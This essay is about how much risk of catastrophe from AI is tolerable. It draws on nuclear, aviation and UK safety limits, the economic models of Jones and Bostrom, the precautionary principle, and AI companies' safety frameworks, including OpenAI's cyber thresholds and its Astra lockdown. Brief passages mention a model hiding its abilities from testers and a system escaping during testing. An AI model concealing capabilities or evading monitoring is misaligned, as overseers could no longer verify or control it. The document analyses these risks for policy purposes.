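Airlines have fatal accidents far more often than that, about once in 5.6 million flights in recent years, partly because bad weather and crew mistakes also cause crashes, and partly because the standard applies to each critical system separately. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the standard as the maximum chance per hour that a function such as flight control will fail.

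By the usual account, regulators worked from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, so regulators set a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways of failing catastrophically, a round number rather than a count, and gave each an equal share of the target, or one per billion flight hours.

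The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals relative to the other risks people face. It issued a trial version in 1983, four years after the Three Mile Island accident, and adopted the goals in 1986 after public comment. For people living near a nuclear power station, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the station should be no more than 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. At the American death rates of the time, these limits came to a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million for accidents and 1 in 500,000 for cancer.

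These figures are much lower than the UK's upper limit, but the commission uses them as goals to guide its rules, and a station can miss them without breaking the law. The goals also change as other risks change. If roads and homes become safer, the goal for reactor accidents becomes stricter, because it is set at 0.1% of the risk from other accidents.

### A 5% risk and the UK limit

Levy and Perl find that no major set of rules for AI says in numbers what risk is acceptable, so any comparison has to borrow a limit from another field. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. To compare this with the UK limit, we have to turn it into an annual risk. Suppose the 5% covers the next 100 years and the risk, *p*, is the same every year. The chance of getting through all 100 years is then 95%:

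(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95, so *p* = 1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.00051

This is about 1 in 1,950 a year. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it would be the same, roughly five times the UK's upper limit for the public. The table converts some other figures in the same way.

| Chance over 100 years | Annual risk | Compared with the UK upper limit | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
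| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000,000 | One-hundredth | The UK's "broadly acceptable" level |
| 0.5% | 1 in 20,000 | Half | A tenth of the researchers' 2023 median |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | Equal | The UK's upper limit for the public |
| 5% | 1 in 1,950 | About 5 times | The researchers' 2023 median |
| 10% | 1 in 950 | About 10 times | The researchers' 2024 median |

A regulator could not use this result to ban anything, because the 5% is only an opinion. Engineers estimate the risk from a reactor by recording how often its parts fail and working out which combinations of failures would release radiation. They generally choose cautious figures where they are unsure. Even so, HSE warns of considerable uncertainty, especially about mistakes by operators who misunderstand what the reactor is doing. The survey's main question also set no date, so the annual risk depends on the period assumed. If the whole 5%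 fell within the next 20 years, the annual risk would be about 1 in 390.

HSE's limit also covers only deaths, while the 5% includes disempowerment. If only a tenth of the 5% refers to extinction, the annual risk of death is about 1 in 20,000, which is within the UK limit. That is still 50 times the "broadly acceptable" level, so the duty to reduce the risk would apply if the UK scheme covered AI. The same duty would apply to any chance of extinction from AI this century above 0.01%.

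Extinction is also very different from many separate deaths. If 8 billion people each faced a separate 1 in 1,950 annual risk of death, about 4 million would die every year and humanity would carry on. A 1 in 1,950 annual risk of extinction has the same expected number of deaths, but it would kill nobody in almost every year until it killed everyone at once. HSE's upper limit is meant for a danger that leaves most people alive to investigate what went wrong and prevent it from happening again.

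HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people gives some idea of how much this could matter. One common way to extend such a limit is to lower the tolerable frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit for an accident that killed 8 billion people would then be about 1 in 800 billion a year, and the researchers' median would be some 400 million times too high, instead of five times.

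That figure can't be taken literally, because HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not hold even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. But the figure does suggest that 1 in 10,000 is too lenient for extinction, even if the 5% estimate is too high.

### Consent to an imposed risk

When HSE drew up its scheme, a British woman who decided to have a child had a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance of dying as a result. The limit for someone living near a chemical plant is also 1 in 10,000, but per year. The woman chooses her risk because she wants a child, whereas the plant's neighbours may never have agreed to the plant and may get nothing from it. Similarly, a dam puts people in the valley below at risk, while many of those who benefit live far away.

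Asking each of these people for consent would be fairest in principle, but any one of them could then stop every dam and power station. If the owner decided, the person who profits would be accepting a risk on behalf of those who don't. HSE leaves the decision to Parliament and the public. Experts should supply the best estimates they can, but the people who have to bear a risk should make the final judgement on whether it is tolerable.

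Starr took a similar view. According to Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, he thought that a technologist's role in a democracy is only to measure risk, and that letting experts also decide how much risk is acceptable is a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about risk that belong to the public. Campos and colleagues, who want AI companies to adopt numerical limits, agree that regulators should in principle set the tolerable level through a democratic process, but would have each company state its own until regulators do.

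Democratic approval can leave a minority exposed, since a majority can vote for a dam that endangers a few hundred people in one valley. A fixed upper limit on risk gives those people some protection, because it applies to each of them however much everyone else gains. HSE describes this as an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Compensation can also make an imposed risk fairer, except to people killed in an accident.

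Public discussion can also involve very few people. Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, shows that 24 organisations and individuals had commented on HSE's draft by July of that year, in a country of about 57 million. Anyone else who knew about the draft could have objected, but the silence of people who had never heard of it is a weak form of consent.

A national government can't consent to a risk on behalf of people in other countries. HSE noted that an accident at some French reactors could affect southern Britain, where people have no vote in French elections. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are mostly in the United States and China. Even if the US Congress voted to accept the risk after a full public debate, it would be consenting only for Americans. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot would die in an AI-caused extinction along with OpenAI's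 investors, but has much less to gain than they do and no vote in either country.

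## How much risk of catastrophe could be worth taking

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb also took a risk on behalf of everyone on Earth. They had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran one of the project's main laboratories, reportedly decided that the work should go on only if calculations put the chance of disaster below three in a million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the story to a 1959 magazine article by the writer Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton.

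### Compton's limit

The evidence for that number is thin. Buck's article appeared 14 years after the first test, and people who retell it disagree about what it said. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives her figure as "slightly less" than one in three million, which is about a ninth of three in a million. It also describes this as the risk Compton had calculated, whereas in the other version three in a million is the most he would accept.

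There is better evidence that Compton worried. In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, had told Compton about the danger. Compton treated it as a main reason for giving the bomb work a separate site. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, was much less worried. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying that the calculations had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

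At high enough temperatures, nitrogen nuclei in the air can fuse and release heat, but the reaction spreads only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot electrons radiate energy away, and air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes. In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument, deliberately exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted far more readily than was likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

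At the worst temperatures, energy losses were only about 1.6 times gains, though no bomb then planned could heat enough air to reach them. Even with a big enough bomb, a further loss of energy to light, through a process called Compton scattering, would have stopped the reaction. The three physicists still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 two scientists at another American weapons laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

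The atmosphere can't burn if this physics is right, so a figure like three in a million doesn't come from the physics. If Compton did use a number, it must have been a judgement of how likely the physicists were to have missed something.

The limit also looks less strict when we count expected deaths. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. That is far fewer than the Second World War killed, but Compton apparently didn't think in those terms. Buck quoted him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. In 1946 another physicist, Percy Bridgman, wrote of a planned underwater test that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe seemed "exceedingly weak". He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics.

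By comparison, the AI researchers' 2023 median of 5% is nearly 17,000 times Compton's supposed limit.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very small calculated risk deserves suspicion. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving the chance of it if the argument is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made a slip in the arithmetic. The full probability has two parts:

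P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate a risk of 3 in a million. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 arguments of this kind contains a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds 10 in a million, which brings the total to about 13 in a million, more than four times Compton's limit.

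Suppose the physicists improve their calculation until it gives 1 in a billion. The total risk falls only from 13 in a million to 10 in a million, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance of a flaw. A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions would help much more. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million.

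The calculated risk is therefore hard to trust when it is much smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. The true risk is still smaller than the chance of a mistake, because most mistaken calculations would not be followed by a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues used as their test case the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create something that would destroy the planet. They concluded that the risk was larger than the official estimates, though it could still be very small.

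Bomb designers later made a mistake of this kind, even though they were capable people working on the physics they knew best. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction.

For AI, there are only arguments to check, and the same reasoning weakens very high estimates of the risk as well as very low ones. If the case for a 99% chance of extinction has a 1 in 3 chance of being wrong, and the risk is 5% if it is wrong, the overall risk is about 68%. One response is to leave room for error, as engineers do with bridges. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend setting limits on AI risk with a safety margin for uncertain estimates in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*.

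### Growth against extinction

A limit like Compton's leaves out what people would gain by taking the risk. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts both sides into one equation. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, supposes that advanced AI makes the economy grow much faster but brings some chance of human extinction every year that people use it. They should keep using it until

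v(c*) = g / δ

The symbols have these meanings.

- g is the yearly growth in consumption that AI makes possible. Jones uses 10%, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years.
- δ (delta) is the chance each year that AI ends humanity.
- c is what an average person consumes in a year, and c* is the level at which people should stop using AI.
- v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In full, v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, with death counted as zero, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar.

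Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that they value a year of life at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is currently around 6. If AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the expected loss from using it for another year is 1% of 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the gamble is worth it. At a 2% risk the expected loss is 12%, and people should not use AI at all. Jones says he made up these two risks to show how the trade-off works.

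At the 1% risk, people should stop once v has risen from 6 to 10. v rises as people get richer because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from each extra dollar. How fast v rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Wellbeing added by each doubling of consumption | How long to use AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
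|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as the previous doubling | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | Half the previous doubling | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter of the previous doubling | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1, it is worth taking a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2 or more, money can't raise wellbeing above a certain limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it.

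In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk that people take when they first adopt AI. If γ is 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. If AI brought infinite consumption immediately, the maximum would rise only to 7.1%.

Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of the 100 he assumes, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when it is 3. An extra century of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra car does, and someone who risks death for it is risking years of life to gain more of them.

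By this calculation, the researchers' 2023 median estimate of 5% is almost exactly at the limit of acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, and well below the limit if AI doubles their lifespan. But nobody knows whether AI will do that, and the 5% also covers outcomes other than extinction.

Jones acknowledges two omissions in his analysis. Waiting might make AI safer, in which case the best choice could be to use it later. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than he estimates.

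The risk worth taking under the equation also depends on how much money a person has. Extra money matters more to someone who has little, so poor people could reasonably accept more risk than rich ones. If the growth reached Malawi, a farmer there might have better reason to accept the risk than an investor in OpenAI.

### Counting only people now alive

In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom called reducing existential risk humanity's main moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view, in which people who might be born in the future count as well as those alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asks what would be best for people who already exist.

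His simplest calculation takes one line. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Suppose superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is around 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that building it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

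That holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Some 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves greatly, so he thinks doing without superintelligence is not safe. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind, while an AI catastrophe could kill everyone.

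The 97% applies only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Waiting is usually possible, and safety research might reduce the danger in the meantime. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A rate of 10% means the remaining risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
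|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only if safety research progresses at a moderate pace, fast enough for waiting to help but not so fast that a short wait would be enough. Bostrom thinks this research would advance fastest just after developers had a finished system to study, so he generally favors building the system quickly and then pausing before release.

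These times are probably too short, because Bostrom's simple model gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, 1 in 40, to match the 40 years they have left. At that rate, nearly 5% of people would die during a two-year wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.5% of the world's population would die in that time, since many people are young. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three.

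Including future people changes the answer much more. Suppose humanity could last another 100,000 years with 100 million births a year, which would mean 10 trillion more people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save about 100 billion lives on average, compared with 80 million if we counted only the 8 billion people alive now. If superintelligence would have prevented every death, delaying it by two years would mean about 124 million more deaths. A two-year delay that cut the risk by one point would therefore be easily worthwhile if we counted future people, but would do more harm than good if we didn't.

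Bostrom says he is leaving the impersonal view for later work and that his results don't amount to a policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In Bostrom's defence, governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But many people care about their grandchildren, including ones not yet born, and few parents would accept a 90% chance of killing their children in exchange for a 10% chance that the family would live for centuries.

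### The precautionary principle

Jones and Bostrom both need a probability of catastrophe to reach a conclusion. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for cases where scientists can't confidently estimate one.

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. It doesn't require governments to act against every possible danger, and they must still consider costs. If we extended it to AI, a government could not reject a safety law just because estimates of extinction risk are unreliable, but it could still reject the law for being too expensive.

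Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A company, for example, would have to show that its product was safe before selling it. The 2025 call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely is effectively a strong version.

A strong precautionary rule would stop almost any new technology if it were applied to everything. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has therefore tried to specify when extreme caution makes sense. He starts with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He follows John Rawls in thinking that this rule is reasonable only under certain conditions.

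1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, because otherwise any imaginable disaster would be enough to forbid anything. Ignition of the atmosphere was realistic enough to investigate in 1942, but it would not have met this requirement after 1979.

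AI plausibly meets the first condition, and extinction clearly meets the third. Whether AI meets the second depends on what its benefits would be. That is also the assumption that matters most in Jones's model, even though maximin and his approach are usually presented as rivals. If AI would mainly make comfortable people richer, they would care little about the gain, and maximin looks sensible. But someone whose cancer it would cure would care a great deal.

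The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Keeping a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe protects people from side effects, but some patients will die without it. The principle would therefore require a regulator to forbid both selling the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at one danger and ignore the others. With AI, some people may think only of machines escaping control and forget the diseases that AI might cure, while others may think of the cures and forget the risk of losing control.

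Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that a precaution has to be proportionate. In the philosopher Daniel Steel's version, whoever uses the principle first states how severe a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, to justify a precaution. They then apply the same test to the precaution's own side effects. If those effects fall short of that threshold, the principle allows the precaution. If several precautions pass, they choose the least costly. If a pause in AI could delay cures but could not plausibly cause extinction, Steel's test would not rule out both pausing and continuing.

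This answers Sunstein's objection to a rule against every risk, but it makes the principle less simple. Someone still has to judge how likely and how severe the side effects are, which is close to the weighing of costs and benefits that the principle was supposed to avoid. Sunstein accepts special caution about catastrophes, so the two sides disagree less about extinction than about most other subjects.

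A pause could also have worse side effects than delaying cures, and Bostrom lists several. Less careful countries might carry on alone, or governments might exempt their armed forces and push the work into secret military programmes. AI could advance abruptly after the pause because chips and methods had kept improving during it. Enforcing the pause might require surveillance that outlasted the emergency. If any of these could plausibly lead to extinction or a permanent loss of freedom, the pause itself would fail Steel's test. Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, so for now they justify designing a pause carefully but not rejecting one.

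### A two-year pause

Suppose that for two years every country stopped training AI systems more capable than today's and used the time for safety research. Suppose also that going ahead now carries a 5% chance of extinction. How far would the pause have to lower that risk to be worth the delay?

The table applies Jones's and Bostrom's equations to a two-year wait, a case neither of them calculated. The rows based on Jones assume 2% growth during the pause and 10% afterwards, and give less weight to people who live later.

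| Assumptions | The 5% risk must fall to | Yearly fall needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 2, AI only brings growth | 4.8% | 2% |
| Jones, γ = 1, AI only brings growth | 3.7% | 14% |
| Jones, γ = 2, AI also halves the death rate | 3.9% | 12% |
| Bostrom, people now alive, actual death rate | 3.7% | 14% |
| Bostrom, people now alive, his assumed death rate | 0.3% | 77% |
| Same delay, counting 10 trillion future people | 4.999% | 0.01% |

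If more money adds little to people's wellbeing, pausing AI development is justified even if it improves safety only slightly. If AI would also greatly lengthen lives, the pause must improve safety much more to be justified. Bostrom's own version of the calculation requires an enormous improvement, mainly because he overstates how many people would die during the pause. If every future person counts equally, almost any improvement is enough.

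Nobody has measured how fast a pause would reduce the risk. In some of his scenarios, Bostrom guesses that the risk would fall by 10% a year before developers have a system as capable as people. A two-year pause would then cut the 5% risk to about 4%, which is low enough only in the first and last rows. He guesses that progress would be much faster just after such a system exists, so a two-year pause starting then would cut the risk to about 2.5%, which is low enough in every row except the one with his assumed death rate. By these guesses, a pause just before releasing a very capable system is easier to defend than the same pause today. But it would be harder to arrange, because the company or country holding the system would be under the greatest pressure to use it. The pause would also start too late if the system were dangerous enough to escape during testing.

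The economist Houlden also ran into the problem that Ord and colleagues describe when trying to calculate the best length for a pause. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden's forum post extending Jones's model, had an error in the code behind its table of pauses. The post now opens with a correction from August 2025, and the corrected version finds that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

The weak precautionary principle supports the pause if it is a cost-effective way to reduce the danger, so a government would need some idea of how fast safety research advances. A strong version would require a pause longer than two years if developers still couldn't show that their systems were safe, because a fixed end date doesn't depend on what they have learned. Maximin favours the pause if people would lose little by waiting and the worst thing a pause could cause is less bad than extinction. A healthy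 30-year-old can probably accept the first condition, but it may not hold for an 80-year-old with heart failure, who might die before the two years are over.

All of these results assume that every country stops. If the United States stopped alone and China carried on with less attention to safety, the risk might not fall at all, and everyone would still have waited two years for the benefits.

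## Thresholds set in advance for AI

A company that has just built a very capable model will be under pressure to release it, so the best time to decide what would stop a release is before the model exists. Twelve AI companies have published such rules for their own models. In 2026, OpenAI's rules faced their first serious test, and Anthropic dropped the strongest promise from its rules.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

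A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which someone must act. For example, Britain's limit for people living near an industrial plant is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest a limit on how much a new AI system may raise the chance of cybercriminals doing a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold is an ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers by itself, that requires action once an AI system has it, regardless of the estimated probability of harm.

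Developers use capability thresholds because a model's abilities are easier to test than its risk is to estimate. A company can test a model on a mock corporate network and see how far it gets. To estimate the risk, it would also have to know how many criminals will use the model, how well their victims defend themselves and how much damage each successful attack does. Koessler and colleagues think such estimates are still too unreliable to use in deciding whether to release a model. They advise companies to choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which abilities would push the risk above it, and base their decisions mainly on tests of those abilities.

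Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show how a company could get from an ability to a risk. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 6%, the harm rises by $140 million, to $240 million. Suppose the company could cut that increase by three quarters, to $35 million, by giving the model only to vetted users. If the limit on extra harm were $100 million a year, the company could release the model to vetted users but not to the public, although its abilities are the same in both cases.

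Real figures are much less certain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe the other values in their model as their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

### The steps of a safety framework

A developer's safety framework is a published policy on how the company will find and control severe risks from its models. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Most developers' frameworks follow roughly the same steps.

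1. The company names a dangerous ability and describes how it could lead to harm. Most companies cover two to four areas, usually from a list of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control.
2. It defines one or more levels of that ability.
3. It tests new models to see whether they reach those levels.
4. If a model reaches a level, the company adds the safeguards for that level, such as stronger security against theft or closer monitoring of users.
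5. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company halts development or release until they are.

Testing can confirm that a model is able to break in, but it can also miss that ability. The testers may have given the model the wrong tools or instructions, and a sufficiently capable model might hide what it can do. A careful company would therefore set its threshold for acting some way below the dangerous level.

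Raman and colleagues say that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Many thresholds are too vague for that. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that companies often fail to specify whether they mean a model used by a novice or by an expert. A model that is useless to a beginner could still make a professional hacker much more dangerous, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions.

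Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much risk it adds beyond that of AI systems already available. Suppose companies allow each new model to increase the number of successful attacks by up to 5% over the best existing model. After 15 such releases, attacks could double without any company breaking its rule. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that European transport rules also compare new systems with existing ones. But those rules allow no increase in risk, so it can't build up this way.

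### The survey of 166 experts

Companies currently choose their own thresholds, and few experts think they should do so alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a team from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. The table shows their average agreement with some of the statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A red line here means an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

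| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the choice of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| A company should pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
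| A company should pause if a model crosses a capability threshold and adequate safeguards are not possible | 0.83 |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Experts from the private sector were less supportive of companies notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold. They averaged 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

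The experts rated input from the general public lower (0.66) than input from AI companies (1.12) or from the people most affected by the risks (1.04). For a danger such as extinction, the people most affected are the general public. Some participants doubted that the public knows enough to contribute usefully, another instance of the deficit model.

The experts did not strongly support any one way of choosing an acceptable level of risk. They gave mild support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and none to Chauncey Starr's method of looking at the risks people already run (−0.02). They were also evenly split on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they did not trust the estimates.

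The survey team didn't ask whether thresholds are the right tool, so the results don't show that experts think thresholds will work. Only 116 people completed the survey, and they answered before the events of 2026.

### Undefined risk tolerance

The companies' own documents contain little that outsiders can verify. In an assessment dated December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many of the gaps probably result from the companies' choices.

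Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Britain's limit for major industrial accidents specifies both a number of deaths (50) and a maximum yearly chance (1 in 5,000). OpenAI specifies how much harm counts as severe, but not what chance of it the company would accept. Its threshold is thousands of people dead or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Elon Musk's company xAI uses a lower threshold for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, also without a probability. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it. Policies like these could be consistent with either a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster.

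The promises to halt are also loose. Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" made a disaster possible, so it could continue if a rival's model already made the same disaster possible. xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. None of the 12 companies scored above 50% for a clear commitment to stop when safeguards fall short.

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies have written, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Their organisation, SaferAI, has a stake in the results. It took its criteria from a proposal that some of its researchers helped write, and it contributed to the framework of G42, the company that came third. But anyone can check the main finding by looking for a probability in the frameworks.

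### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that AI developers have adopted the terms of safety engineering without its standards, a practice they call "safety revisionism". One of their examples is the safety case, which in the nuclear and defence industries is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The acceptable level of risk is set first, and engineers then have to show that their system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses a safety case to help set the target, so the developer both chooses the standard and declares that it has met it.

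Safety engineers also put numbers on how reliable a safeguard must be. At the strictest of four standard levels, a protective system such as an emergency shutdown may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI developers claim, for example, that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but they give no failure rate and do not define a catastrophe.

Khlaaf and Myers West also doubt that general tests of ability can establish safety. Aviation regulators approve a specific design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles is poor evidence that it can safely help select military targets. Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about military uses, where an official might approve a dangerous system because its paperwork contains familiar terms.

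The best reply to this argument comes from Koessler and colleagues, though they were not responding to it. They also want limits on risk, and they think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set them. But risk estimates are still so rough that a company could stay under almost any numerical limit by choosing convenient assumptions. That is harder to do when outsiders can watch a model break into a test network. Companies can also run such tests now, whereas a democratic decision on acceptable risk might take years.

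This is a good defence of capability tests, but it doesn't justify the borrowed terms, because a company could run the same tests without calling the result a safety case. Even though nobody can measure the chance of extinction, it also doesn't justify leaving out numbers that companies could measure today, such as how often testers get past their safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that no framework sets a clear limit on this, such as 1% of attempts.

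### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's framework defines two levels of cyberattack capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks from them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

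In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity risk for the first time: GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, this level required OpenAI to meet a set standard of security, add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would start with restrictions to keep criminals from using the model. He also argued for releasing such models quickly, so that people could fix weak software before more powerful models arrived. Reaching High changed how OpenAI released the model but did not stop the release.

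At the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls for such models. Stelling and colleagues had found that OpenAI described the security measures for High models in detail but not those for Critical ones. OpenAI had set the Critical level without finishing its rules, and only six months passed between its first High model and the first sign of a Critical one.

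That sign came in early August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, but let other work continue. The company also isolated its testing, encrypted the model more strongly and monitored it for risky actions. By acting before it was sure, OpenAI left the kind of safety margin that a careful company would.

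Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. By mid-August OpenAI had also paused some of its training. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, explains in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that teams could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. A pause like this can work if the standard is good.

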